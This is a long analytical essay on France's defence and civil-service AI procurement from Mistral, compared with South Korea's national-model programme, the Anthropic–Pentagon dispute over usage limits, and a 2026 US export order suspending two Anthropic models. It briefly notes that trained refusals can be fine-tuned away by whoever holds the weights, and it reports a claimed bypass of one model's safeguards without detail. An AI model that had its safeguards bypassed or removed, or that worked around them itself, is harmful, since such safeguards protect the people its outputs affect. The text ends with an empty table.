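Both the civil service and the armed forces ministry have combined in-house development with AI from outside companies. DINUM's engineers wrote Albert's gateway, but companies in the United States, China and France trained most of the models behind it, as the table shows. The civil service's own assistant runs on a model from Mistral. The armed forces ministry built GenIAl itself before it signed with Mistral. In June 2026, the government decided to open GenIAl's most advanced tools to two civilian ministries, justice and interior, so that they could process sensitive data and speed up visa applications.

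Both administrations use large language models developed by others rather than training their own from scratch, and they write or commission the software around them. They differ in how much work they pay the model's developer to do.

### The case for building

DINUM can change supplier quickly because it runs the gateway itself. If Mistral raised its prices or OpenAI stopped publishing models, DINUM could put another model behind the same name. Ministries would have to retest their applications, but not buy a new system. For AI that writes software, DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (3 December 2026) requires administrations to avoid excessive dependence on one model or supplier and to keep their models replaceable. The rules extend to systems marked *diffusion restreinte* but not to classified networks or command systems, so a large part of the military's AI falls outside them.

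The work also gives the civil service its own AI engineers, who can check suppliers' claims as AMIAD's engineers do for the armed forces. The civil service engineers also publish code that other administrations can reuse.

DINUM has done this with little money. It committed €8.7 million to AI between 2023 and 2025, and government departments committed €26.2 million, according to the inspectorates' English summary, IGAS, IGF and IGA (2026). The armed forces ministry planned to spend around €300 million on AI in 2025 alone, although that figure also covers weapons, sensors and supercomputers. DINUM's budget pays for only a small team, which cannot offer every ministry the support a large supplier could. OpenAI and Alibaba also don't have to help when one of their free models misreads a French benefits form, and DINUM can't stop either company from keeping its next model to itself.

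### The case for buying

There is little French evidence that commercial models are stronger, which is the usual argument for buying them. DITP compared officials who had the Assistant with officials who had no AI, so its experiment does not show whether Mistral Medium does better than the free models on Albert API. DINUM's advice to use gpt-oss-120b as an alternative suggests that the free model is good enough for many jobs. And most testers preferred commercial tools that the state does not host.

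Access to the supplier's engineers is a better reason to pay Mistral. It helps a military unit that wants a model fine-tuned on secret maintenance reports far more than an official who needs help rewriting a letter. The armed forces therefore have a stronger case for paying Mistral than the civil service does, at least for work that GenIAl cannot already do.

They have also published less evidence of results. Secrecy justifies withholding tests on intelligence reports, but it doesn't explain why the ministry has published nothing on whether an assistant saves its staff time on ordinary emails. DITP measured that with only 33 volunteers and two markers.

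## Early 2026: reactions in South Korea and other countries

The agreement attracted little reaction outside France. The trade press reported it in January 2026, but foreign officials and columnists who discussed Mistral that year were mostly interested in the company as an AI supplier that was neither American nor Chinese. This was especially true in South Korea, which has aims similar to France's and several companies able to train large language models.

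### What South Korean officials wanted

The Korean case for domestic military AI predates the French contract. Ha Jung-woo, a former executive of the internet company Naver who became the president's AI secretary in 2025, had argued that a country could not entrust critical infrastructure for diplomacy or defence to foreign firms, according to The Diplomat (2025). He also objected that early American models wrote "Sea of Japan" for what Koreans call the East Sea. Hosting the same model on a Korean military server would not change the name it uses.

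In March 2026, after reports that American forces had used AI in Venezuela and Iran, a senior South Korean presidential adviser called for the country to strengthen its own AI quickly (Yoo, 2026, *Reported US military AI use underscores need for sovereign AI*). The adviser thought the United States was unlikely to share such technology. This worry that an ally would never offer its best systems differs from the usual French arguments for sovereignty, which concern a foreign supplier that might read the customer's data or cut off the service.

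Twelve days later, Yoo (2026) wrote in *AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul* that South Korean officials thought AI could become a deterrent comparable to nuclear weapons. South Korea, unlike France, has no nuclear weapons. Its armed forces are also shrinking as the population ages, which gives them another reason to automate.

### Mistral in Seoul

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, travelled to Seoul with President Emmanuel Macron three months after the French ministry announced the agreement. At his own request, Mensch met Ha and Lim Moon-young, vice chair of Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, on 3 April. Both sides called sovereign AI central to national competitiveness, according to DigitalToday's *National AI Strategy Committee discusses South Korea France AI cooperation with Mistral*. They discussed business opportunities and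 combining Korean chips with Mistral's models. The committee's account does not mention the French military contract. The French and South Korean defence ministers met in Seoul the same day to discuss military and industrial cooperation, according to the South Korean ministry's *Strengthening Complementary Cooperation in Defense and Defense Industry* (2026).

Lee Jung-woo's column in Bizhankook, *A 33-Year-Old Startup Founder Next to Lee Jae-yong*, came closer to the subject. Lee warned that the CLOUD Act exposed a defence company's design data if the company used an American cloud provider. But the column was mainly about industrial policy. Researchers founded Mistral on their own and proved themselves in the market before the French state gave them political support. Lee asked whether Korea had the research base to produce such companies and was ready to give them a leading role in its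 diplomacy. Lee did not cite the framework agreement, although it would have been a good example of state support.

By June, Jang's *미·중 AI 패권 틈새 노린 코히어·미스트랄AI* (2026) had presented Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere as a third source of models for governments and firms that wanted to depend less on the United States and China.

Park (2026) reports in *French Mistral Valued at 33 Trillion* that when Samsung Electronics later led Mistral's September funding round, the two companies also agreed to develop AI that Samsung would run on its own premises to design and make chips. Samsung wants to protect its chip designs, much as the French ministry wants to protect its documents. Park also lists Korean investors from 2024, including a fund backed by Naver, which now offers the Korean military a domestic alternative to foreign AI.

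That same month, the two countries signed 16 memoranda during the Korean president's state visit to France and revised their agreement on protecting military secrets, according to *한-프랑스 'MOU 16건' 군사안보·AI·원전 밀착* (Shim, Han and Kim, 2026). Such an agreement sets out how each country must protect classified information it receives from the other. The two ministries would need one before AMIAD could share, for example, secret test results on Mistral's models, but nothing public suggests that they plan to do so.

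### The Korean national model programme

South Korea's science ministry is trying to produce national AI models through a competition, the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which Koreans shorten to Dokpamo. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The state lends the teams graphics processors, tests their models and eliminates teams after each round.

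Five teams started in August 2025: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, the AI firm of the games company NCSoft. The Korean ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, and another start-up, Motif Technologies, joined later. Naver Cloud had used an image-reading component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry ruled that its model was not independent enough. Korea therefore applied a stricter definition of sovereignty than the French armed forces ministry, which calls its assistant, GenIAl, sovereign without naming the model behind it.

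The second round, in August 2026, had a maximum of 100 points. Seo (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*, gives the average and the best score for each part:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average | Best score | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmark | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 | Motif |
| Korean state benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 | LG |
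| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 | LG |

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, although Upstage did not come first in any part. Motif was eliminated even though it clearly led on the international benchmark, a set of nine tests run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. Seo (2026) reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* that Motif had 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 before the ministry converted the results into points.

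Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had scored lower on usability and that the gaps were tiny in every part of the evaluation (Ahn, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence that any team had systematically trained its model to the test. Motif appealed, and by 10 September the ministry had dismissed the appeal in a single line, according to Edaily, which published Park's report. Usability is reasonable to score, but the Korean state benchmark barely separated the teams, and the judges' opinions counted for 60 of the 100 points. A military buyer with difficult technical work might have ranked the four teams differently.

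The South Korean ministry expected to spend about 120 billion won (€77 million) on processors for the three remaining teams over six months. Mistral raised almost 40 times as much in its September round, though the Korean companies also spend their own money. When the ministry announced the results in August, it had not yet decided how to run the third round.

### Korean models and the Korean military

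The project is civilian, and Ryu spoke of using the models in industry and the public sector. The published tests cover mathematics, coding, banking tasks and Korean, among other subjects, but include no military exercises, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle an intelligence report.

South Korea's defence ministry set out on 2 September to develop sovereign AI, along with the data, computing infrastructure and legislation to support it, Oh (2026) reported in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*. Korean officials also want to share military data with defence firms and merge separate classified databases into one defence cloud. They looked to the American military's cloud programmes for this, according to Digital Watch's *Defence AI Centre at heart of Korean strategy*.

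Naver Cloud and NC AI, the two companies eliminated in January, were by June pitching their technology to the military, as Lee (2026) described in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*. Naver Cloud explained its approach in more detail at a seminar for the defence ministry and the armed forces on 18 September. Choi (2026), in *왜 네이버가 국방에?*, describes two stages:

1. Engineers first train a "semi-finished" model outside the military network, using public data and unclassified military data.
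2. They then take the model and their tools onto the closed defence network and finish training it there on classified data.

Mistral has promised to fine-tune models on defence data, which probably involves a similar process. Most of the expensive computing can happen on ordinary commercial machines, but after the second stage the model has to stay on the classified network. If Naver later releases a better base model, the engineers have to repeat the second stage.

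Yu Kyung-bum, who runs Naver Cloud's defence business, suggested starting with logistics, training and administration, where the military already has data and can measure the results. These are also the most likely first uses of Mistral's products in France. Naver Cloud's head of AI technology also showed a simulation of AI controlling a drone and said the company was testing the system on real aircraft, but would not identify the aircraft or who was running the tests.

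Yu told the audience that in defence, sovereignty was a condition of survival. Eight months earlier, the science ministry had found Naver Cloud's model too dependent on Chinese weights. The ruling concerned only one component, and Naver has trained its own language models for years, but a military customer would have good reason to ask where every component came from. The seminar was also a sales pitch, and Naver Cloud did not announce a military order there.

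### Where the French example fits Korea

The French contract would be most useful to South Korea as an example of how to buy AI. Yu complained that AI models change within months while weapons procurement takes far longer, and asked the military to pay for continuous improvement by subscription instead of ordering one-off systems. A framework agreement would meet part of that request, but it does not guarantee continuous improvement.

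Yu also said that separate military projects each built their own infrastructure, models and applications, so the results never became a national asset. France created AMIAD partly because its armed services had duplicated one another's AI projects. A similar agency in Seoul could test models and negotiate with suppliers for all the services.

Copying France's choice of a single company would be riskier. Mistral had no obvious French rival of similar size, whereas at least six Korean companies have competed to build national models. Their rankings also change quickly. LG had the best benchmark score in the first round, with 33.6 points out of 40, but came last on the international benchmark in the second. If Korea's defence ministry had signed a three-year contract with the early leader alone, it might have regretted the decision within months. A framework with several suppliers competing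 for each follow-on contract would suit Korea better.

The alliance with the United States is a bigger difference between South Korea and France. The Korean and American armies plan to fight under a combined command, so Korean software has to exchange orders and intelligence with American systems. The United States also supplies some of the intelligence on Korean networks and can restrict how Korea uses it. Even if Korea replaced an American model with a Korean one, it could still need American permission to train it on some of the most useful data. France works closely with allies too, but it commands its own forces and has its own nuclear deterrent.

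South Korea has more influence than France over the supply of chips, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI processors need. But its science ministry lends Korean teams Nvidia's B200 processors to train sovereign models, so they rely on an American company, as French teams do.

### Governments that bought or cooperated

Two other governments with military ties to Mistral began working with the company before France announced its agreement. Luxembourg signed its defence contract in June 2025, so it cannot have been reacting to the French one. Investors may see the French and Luxembourg contracts as a pattern. Sacra's investor analysis, *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*, presents them as a way into government budgets reserved for European suppliers.

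Singapore's defence technology agency, DSTA, also announced work with Mistral in 2025. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, it has since expanded the collaboration to include AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, and navigation for autonomous drones. Singapore has thus named a use in military equipment, while France has published only general research themes and a right to buy Mistral's products.

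Elsewhere in Europe, governments were trying to reduce their dependence on the American data company Palantir. *디지털 주권의 이중 구조* (Kim Kyung-jin, 2026), a book by a Korean lawyer, covers the German domestic intelligence service's move away from Palantir and a Dutch defence ministry plan to replace the company's software within two years. The book also treats the blocking of Anthropic's Fable 5 model under American export controls as a warning to allies. These cases show demand for alternatives to American software, but the German and Dutch decisions are not purchases from Mistral.

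NATO members' interest in Arcadia, the French command software that Mistral helped to develop, is also a response to a product separate from the framework agreement. Arcadia would reduce France's dependence on a foreign supplier, but neighbouring countries that adopted it would have to rely on a French one. It failed to win European Union funding in October because it was too French for a programme whose shortlisted bidders came from several countries, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

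Later, in November, the armed forces ministry announced an international defence AI centre in Rennes in which France's allies can take part. It hopes to open the centre in summer 2027 with NATO recognition. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *프랑스, 국방 AI 자립 나선다*, told Korean readers that the aim was to share experience of military AI and reduce dependence on American companies. Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partners* (2026) also reported the plan.

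### Commentators who only wrote

In Ukraine, razomua.media called the agreement "a precedent for the entire EU". Luxembourg's contract came first, and a French contract does not bind other member states. Its article opens with a corporal who spends hours on an intelligence report that Mistral would help process in minutes. Neither the French ministry nor Mistral has published a test that supports this comparison.

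Analysts in Singapore were more cautious. *France’s Military AI Ambitions* (April 2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies, argues that France wants to secure its own forces and become an alternative supplier for countries caught between the United States and China. That description fits Singapore fairly well. In Brazil, Correio do Brasil's *IA Militar Amplia Disputa por Soberania entre Europa e EUA* (2026) likewise presented Mistral as part of a European attempt to depend less on American technology.

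A foreign customer would gain a second source of models from Mistral, but without the French government's influence over the company.

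## Early 2026: which military uses are allowed

In January 2026, the same month the French ministry announced its agreement with Mistral, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Within weeks this led to a public dispute with Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, over whether a supplier may restrict how an army uses its product. In May, a French MP asked Mistral's chief executive what ethical limits the company had set itself.

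### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, where staff used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts left out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave his reasons on 26 February. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

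He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but an AI system could combine them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable to control them, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

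Hegseth had met Amodei on 24 February and given him three days to accept all lawful uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion. The Pentagon threatened to drop Claude, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act, which DW described as Cold War-era legislation. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats were contradictory, since the Pentagon would be calling Claude both a danger to national security and essential to it, and he refused the demand. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter confirming the label, and two days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

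Anthropic went to court, and over the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington, ruling on a different procurement rule, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions.

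OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal. It announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is weaker than these red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes those rules as they stand today, so later changes to them cannot loosen its limits. However, the only rule cited with a date in the published sentences on weapons is a directive about testing.

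OpenAI relied more on how it would deliver the model. It would run the model only in the cloud, keep its own filters in place and have staff with security clearance follow the work. It argued that an autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract doesn't provide. That argument is persuasive for a drone that has to fly through radio jamming, but less so for a weapon with a steady connection to a data centre. On 2 March, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans that covers purchased data, which Amodei had described as a gap. A press article, *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, objected that the public still had to take the company's word for all of this.

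### Mistral's answer

Philippe Latombe, who chairs a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, raised the American dispute when Arthur Mensch testified on 12 May. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mensch replied under oath that Mistral, unlike some others, claimed no right to oversee how the armed forces ministry ultimately used its products. He said the army decides because it has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. He described Mistral's duty as advising, for instance by explaining early in a project how reliable the tools are.

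He also said that Mistral's systems leave the important decisions to humans. About ten designers work on keeping users alert, because people tend to think less the more a machine does for them. He did not present this design aim as a condition of sale. In the same answer, he called AI in autonomous systems indispensable to deterrence and cited Russia's heavy use of it in drones.

Sixteen days later he said more bluntly, "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). The news agency, which has a content deal with Mistral, added that the company's smaller models could go into drones and other weapons. Defence brought in between 10% and 15% of Mistral's revenue. Mensch had told MPs that he was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, which would put defence at €100 million to €150 million at the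 same share. That revenue gives Mistral a commercial reason to promise armies that it won't restrict how they use its models, but the argument from legitimacy may still be right.

Mensch did accept responsibility for choosing whom Mistral works with. The French state also has a say in whether it works with foreign armies, because export controls apply to technology with both civil and military uses.

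Neither Mistral nor the ministry has disclosed whether their agreement excludes any uses, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Given Mensch's comments, Mistral seems unlikely to have asked for such a clause, but the ministry could still have added its own limits.

### Mistral's usage policy

Mistral's published ban on military use hardly affects the armed forces. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), in effect since 28 November 2025, forbids users to generate content related to risky activities such as "weapons development, military and warfare". The ban covers le Chat and other products that people use through Mistral's own platform, but not open-source models or products installed on the infrastructure of a customer or partner.

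A lieutenant who asks le Chat on a private phone to improve an attack order therefore breaks the policy, but the policy does not apply to the same request made to a Mistral model on the ministry's internal network.

Deployment on French infrastructure, as Mistral promised, would normally put the agreement outside the ban. But Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) requires customers who use the company's infrastructure to follow the usage policy, so the ministry would need a contract that says otherwise for any order Mistral served from its own data centres.

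Separate standard terms cover self-hosted products. The version that took effect on 25 March deals mostly with money and protecting the model weights (Mistral AI, 2026). Mistral may audit a customer once a year with ten business days' notice, enter its premises and systems, and order the destruction of unauthorised copies. The ministry has probably negotiated different terms, since it seems unlikely to let a commercial auditor into a secret network on these.

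The self-hosting terms contain no general ban on weapons or surveillance. However, they require customers using speech-generating models to follow the usage policy, even though the policy itself excludes self-hosted products. Read literally, this requirement could bar an army from using a Mistral voice model on its own machines to read translated orders aloud. It looks like careless drafting by lawyers who had civilian voice cloning in mind.

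### What a licence can forbid

Apache 2.0, the licence on many of Mistral's open-weight models, does not restrict what they are used for. The licence allows anyone who has downloaded such a model to use it to plan an attack, including armies that Mistral would refuse as customers. Mistral can't withdraw that permission if it dislikes the result.

Other licences forbid some uses. Meta's terms for its Llama models ruled out military applications, yet in 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army described a military tool they had adapted from a Llama model. Such a ban gives the model's owner grounds to sue or end a contract, but it does not technically prevent the forbidden use. If the model runs on an isolated network, the owner would rarely learn of a breach.

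Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. That works while they keep the weights, but a customer who holds them can fine-tune the refusals away. OpenAI avoids this problem by delivering its models only through the cloud, which keeps the customer dependent on OpenAI. France wants to avoid such dependence. Hosting the models itself protects its secrets and its supply, but also removes most of Mistral's means of checking what the forces do with them. Even if Mensch wanted Anthropic's two exceptions, he would have to trust the ministry to observe them.

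### French doctrine on autonomous weapons

Mensch told MPs that Mistral works within a framework that has democratic legitimacy. For weapons, that framework starts with a promise by the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, who declared in April 2019 that Terminator would not parade down the Champs-Élysées on 14 July, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020). The ministry's Comité d'éthique de la défense, an ethics committee whose members the minister appoints, used that promise to define two categories of weapon system in its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021).

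- **SALA** are lethal autonomous weapon systems. Their programming lets them change their own operating rules beyond the framework that people first set, and calculate a decision to act without a commander's assessment of the situation.
- **SALIA** are lethal weapon systems that include some autonomy. A commander who has assessed the situation may hand them critical tasks, including identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and space. Technical safeguards have to prevent the commander from giving up two duties: assessing the situation and reporting to superiors.

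France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA). The committee agreed because such weapons would break the chain of command, violate a constitutional principle about control of the armed forces, offer no assurance of respect for the laws of war and betray military ethics. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions (SALIA) under conditions. Each mission needs an objective, boundaries and rules of engagement, and only the chain of command may approve new ones, however urgent the situation.

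The French definition of a forbidden weapon is narrower than Amodei's. For example, a drone might lose its radio link and then attack any tank it recognises inside a marked square for the next twenty minutes. It would probably fall under Anthropic's exclusion because it selects and engages targets without a human approving each shot. But in France it can qualify as a SALIA, because a commander set the square, the time and the type of target, and the drone hasn't rewritten its rules.

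Bertrand Rondepierre, AMIAD's director, described much the same situation to MPs, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025). He said that when jamming makes remote control impossible, commanders have to set the conditions for firing in advance. He regarded this as one way of exercising command, and said the agency must give commanders the technical means to remain responsible. The distinction matters for Pendragon, an army project for robot units.

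The policy is still in force. In September 2025, the MP Michèle Tabarot asked the government in *Risques liés à l'usage de l'IA dans les systèmes militaires* what international rules it would support. The armed forces ministry answered on 3 March 2026, during the American dispute but without mentioning it. France wants a ban on fully autonomous systems whose compatibility with international law cannot be guaranteed, and rules for the development and use of lethal weapon systems that integrate autonomy (SALIA).

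Whether the promise holds depends on future governments. CMF's *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat*, a study from a French military association, notes that France first bought drones on the understanding that they would stay unarmed, then quickly chose to arm them. The ethics committee's constitutional argument would make a reversal on SALA more awkward, but the committee's opinions are only advisory.

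### Reviews of new weapons

France has a firmer obligation under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For example, a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians would fail this review. The state does the review itself, and the treaty does not require it to publish the result.

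In its 2025 opinion on military AI, the ethics committee considered that an AI technology is not in itself a weapon. Buying access to Mistral's models would therefore not trigger a review. Some uses could, because they amount to a method or means of combat. The committee wanted a review from start to finish when AI helps to identify or classify targets or to open fire.

Rondepierre did not think AI called these reviews into question, but he said it changed the kind of evidence engineers must supply. They can describe a shell's blast by firing a few dozen shells and measuring the results. To describe how a language model classifies vehicles, they need its error rates over thousands of cases, including vehicles in snow, smoke or camouflage, and the figures hold only for the version they tested.

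That last condition exposes a gap in French procedure, which calls for a new review when an innovation changes a system's functions enough to cast doubt on the earlier opinion. A new version of a model may keep the same function but make different mistakes. Cautious officials would review it again, but the wording does not clearly require them to.

### The AI Act and surveillance

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems sold or used for military, defence or national security purposes, including civilian products, whether modified or not. Its ban on some AI practices and its requirements for high-risk systems therefore do not apply to military targeting tools. The committee gives two reasons for the exclusion: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law takes precedence on the conduct of war.

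Mistral still has duties under the Act for the models it sells to civilian customers. It is less clear whether the Act covers the ministry's office software. For example, a program that sorts applications for a civilian cook's job at a naval base does not have an obviously military purpose. The committee was wary of applying civilian rules to such software because they could slow the ministry down if it later wanted to reuse personnel or logistics data in operations.

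None of these rules on weapons limits surveillance. Inside France, a 2015 law allows intelligence services to intercept communications or use similar techniques only with the prime minister's authorisation, given after an opinion from an independent commission. The law controls the collection of data more closely than its later analysis. Amodei was concerned about what an agency can learn by analysing data it already holds or can buy.

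### Who should set the limits

Mensch's argument rests on accountability, since voters can remove a government and MPs can question a minister, but nobody elected Mistral's board. A supplier with a veto could also use it during a military campaign. The American appeals court took that danger seriously, and a French general would have the same worry about a French company.

Amodei concedes much of this. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that operational decisions belong to the military, not to private companies, and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon found a replacement. His exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". The two chief executives therefore disagree on the fairly narrow question of whether a company may refuse in advance to supply a whole category of lawful use.

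The first argument for such refusals is that much of military AI is secret. A government's democratic legitimacy depends on parliament, courts and the press, which can judge only what they can see. Where use is hidden from them, a clause in a contract is one of the few limits that the ministry cannot change without an outside party's consent. The word "lawful" also offers less protection than it seems to when a practice is too new for any parliament to have debated it.

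But contracts are secret too. OpenAI has published only extracts, and Mistral has published nothing. A Scientific American journalist asked whether Anthropic could uphold its limits once its models were running inside classified networks. On a French self-hosted system, a supplier largely could not. A supplier that insists on its limits can also be easy to replace, as Anthropic found within a day, and those limits may change with the supplier's owners or finances.

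The ministry could avoid several of these problems by publishing its own list of what it will not use language models for. The limits would then come from an elected government, and MPs would have a text to hold it to. France has already done this for SALA. A longer list might reveal something to an enemy, but much less than a description of how a permitted use works.

### Summarising intelligence reports

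An intelligence unit could use a Mistral model to condense 300 overnight reports on a foreign army's movements into two pages by morning. No French rule forbids this, and the ethics committee cites summaries for intelligence commanders as a possible use. A summarizing tool isn't a weapon, so it would not normally need an Article 36 review. Anthropic would also allow this use, since Claude did similar work for the Pentagon.

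The same software, screen and typed instruction could be used on location records from the phones of people living in France instead of the reports. Anthropic's policy on American surveillance would rule this out if applied to France, while Mistral would leave the decision to the state. Neither company could see the change. A contractual ban would guide honest officials and give a whistleblower something to cite, but only an inspector with access to the logs could detect a breach. In this case the state's limits are more practical, provided the inspector does not answer to the unit being inspected.

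The foreign reports carry a risk that neither position addresses. A source of doubtful reliability writes that two lorries "may" be carrying rocket launchers, and the summary places two launchers at the farm. The commander has been misled even though everyone has followed the rules and the contract. Mistral's duty to advise is useful here because its engineers should know how often their models drop such qualifications.

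### Ranking targets

A headquarters with 200 possible targets could use a model to help decide which to strike first. The model would read the reports on each target, estimate its importance and the danger to civilians, and propose the top twenty. An officer would then approve or reject each one. Command software such as Arcadia makes this use easier to picture, but the ministry has not said that it uses a Mistral model to rank targets.

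The committee's 2021 opinion on autonomous weapons does not apply, because it deliberately excludes non-lethal decision-support systems. The 2025 opinion lists targeting and targeting support among possible uses. It requires that humans assess and accept the risk, that the system be tested for each defined use, and that an officer remain free to reject the system's proposals. A general-purpose assistant that the ministry had tested only for drafting letters would not meet the testing requirement if staff began using it to rank targets. Because the ranking helps identify whom to attack, there is also a good case for an Article 36 review.

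Anthropic's exception for weapons would probably not stop the headquarters either, since an officer approves every strike. OpenAI's clause would probably not stop it because the model does not direct a weapon independently. The limits at the centre of the American dispute therefore permit one of the most dangerous likely uses of a language model in war. Mistral's policy of leaving the choice to the army also permits it.

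The key question is then how much the officer actually decides. An officer with thirty minutes for twenty targets has ninety seconds for each, enough to read a paragraph but not to check its sources. The committee accepts that the degree of automation may vary with the intensity of the fighting. It wants tools that can offer an overloaded commander reliable "reflex" solutions, but officers are least likely to overrule the machine when they are overloaded.

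The ministry could set a minimum time for each target, require the officer to open the underlying reports, and record how often officers reject a proposal. A rejection rate close to zero might mean that the model is excellent or that officers aren't checking its proposals. In exercises, instructors could include a few targets that military lawyers have already ruled out and count how many the officers approve.

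## Spring and summer 2026: how far the agreement reduces dependence on foreign suppliers

Arthur Mensch spent most of his hearing on 12 May talking about dependence rather than ethics. In his opening statement, he said Europe obviously could not compete in AI without relying on companies from elsewhere. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he proposed treating sovereignty as a matter of leverage instead. He argued that a country has nothing to bargain with if it imports all its digital services, but gains leverage by making and exporting some of them.

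He was less relaxed about defence. Armies already use AI in their operations centres, he said, and a country that has to import it risks being denied access. He also thought it out of the question to let Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, scan the French army's code.

Cédric O, a former junior minister for digital affairs who co-founded Mistral and became a shareholder, testified the next day. He said that without Mistral, France would have to work with the big American companies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). Both men had a financial interest in this argument, but a month later the US government provided stronger evidence for it than either of them had.

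### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

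The order, a letter from the Commerce Department, required a licence for any export of the models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass.

The legal reasoning matters more to France than the dispute over safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's letter treated remote access to a model as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. If the courts accept the new view, the US government could cut off allies as well as rivals from any American online model by letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued by the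 end of June.

On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure operators use Mythos 5 again, but Fortune (2026) reported that its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

French MPs raised the case within days. Xavier Albertini told the government that AI was no longer a market but a weapon, and asked which sovereign products France could count on next time. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, answered that for uses such as defence "nous ne devons dépendre que de nous-mêmes" (we must depend only on ourselves). He added that the domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with the French company ChapsVision, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*.

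Paul Midy asked how the French would feel if an American president decided whether their Rafale fighters could take off. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*, another MP, René Pilato, interrupted to say they should already be alarmed, because some of the jet's components came from abroad. His point was fair, though France controls the Rafale without making every part of it. The useful question about Mistral's models is likewise which foreign parts they need and how long they would work without them. Lescure accepted Midy's comparison and pointed to €650 million of extra public investment.

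The MPs overstated some of the facts. Albertini said Washington had reserved the models for Americans, but Americans lost access too. Few people in France can have lost access to Mythos, since Anthropic had limited it to about forty organisations, almost all of them American, according to an MP's question in the Assemblée nationale, *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*. None of the MPs named a French military tool that had stopped working. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry into digital dependence, still concluded in July that the "kill switch" was now a reality, as Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reported. He was right that the power to cut off access exists, though this use of it affected two models for less than three weeks.

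In *Fable 5* (2026), Isabelle Szczepanski wrote that Europe had plenty of strategies and plans but lacked the technological results that would free it from decisions made elsewhere.

### What would have stopped in a ministry

Suppose one defence ministry had been using Fable 5 over the internet that June to summarise unclassified reports and fix its logistics software, while a second had been doing the same work with a Mistral model on its own servers.

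| Date | Ministry using Fable 5 online | Ministry running Mistral's weights itself |
|---|---|---|
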